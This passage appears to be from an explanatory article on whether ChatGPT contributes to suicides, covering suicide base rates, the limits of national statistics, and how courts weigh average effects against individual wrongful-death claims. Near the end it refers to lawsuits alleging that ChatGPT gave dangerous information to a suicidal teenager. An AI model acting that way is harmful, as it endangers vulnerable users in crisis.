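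This figure is rough because the suicide rate varies so much with age and sex. The rate is between 2 and 3 per 100,000 for children aged 10 to 14, roughly 19 for people in their late twenties and early thirties, and around 40 for men over 75. ChatGPT's users are younger than the general population, and few are very old, which lowers the expected number. But the national rate also counts small children, who almost never die by suicide and aren't supposed to use ChatGPT, and excluding them raises the expected number.

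The calculation means that finding ChatGPT on a dead person's phone proves very little, since many people who die by suicide will have used it that week for a recipe or an essay. National statistics also can't settle whether ChatGPT raises the risk of suicide. If it raised the risk by 1%, it would add about 95 deaths to the original 9,500, but chance alone can move a total of that size by about 100 from one year to the next. To detect even a 10% difference reliably, researchers would need to follow nearly 12 million people in each of two groups for a year, and only a company like OpenAI has that many users to compare.

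Courts don't need to know ChatGPT's net effect on suicides, because each family's lawsuit concerns one death. If ChatGPT prevented 300 suicides in a year and contributed to 100, the total would fall by 200, but 100 families could still have a claim. Similarly, a widow can sue over an airbag that exploded and killed her husband, even though airbags save thousands of lives.

Courts rely on averages when they have little other evidence. Nobody can look at a tumour and see which chemical caused it, so a plaintiff who blames a chemical may need studies showing that exposure at least doubles the risk. If 10 people in 100,000 normally get a disease and 20 do after exposure, the chemical probably caused about half of the cases in the exposed group. No study of chatbots comes close to showing a doubling of suicides. The families can try to make their case without one because the logs record what ChatGPT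 wrote to each person shortly before their death.

ChatGPT's average effect on users becomes relevant when a jury weighs the risks of a design against its benefits. OpenAI could then point to people ChatGPT has helped through a crisis. But the jury would be judging the feature the family objects to, not ChatGPT as a whole, and the comfort other users got from talking to it would be a poor defence of giving a suicidal teenager dangerous information.
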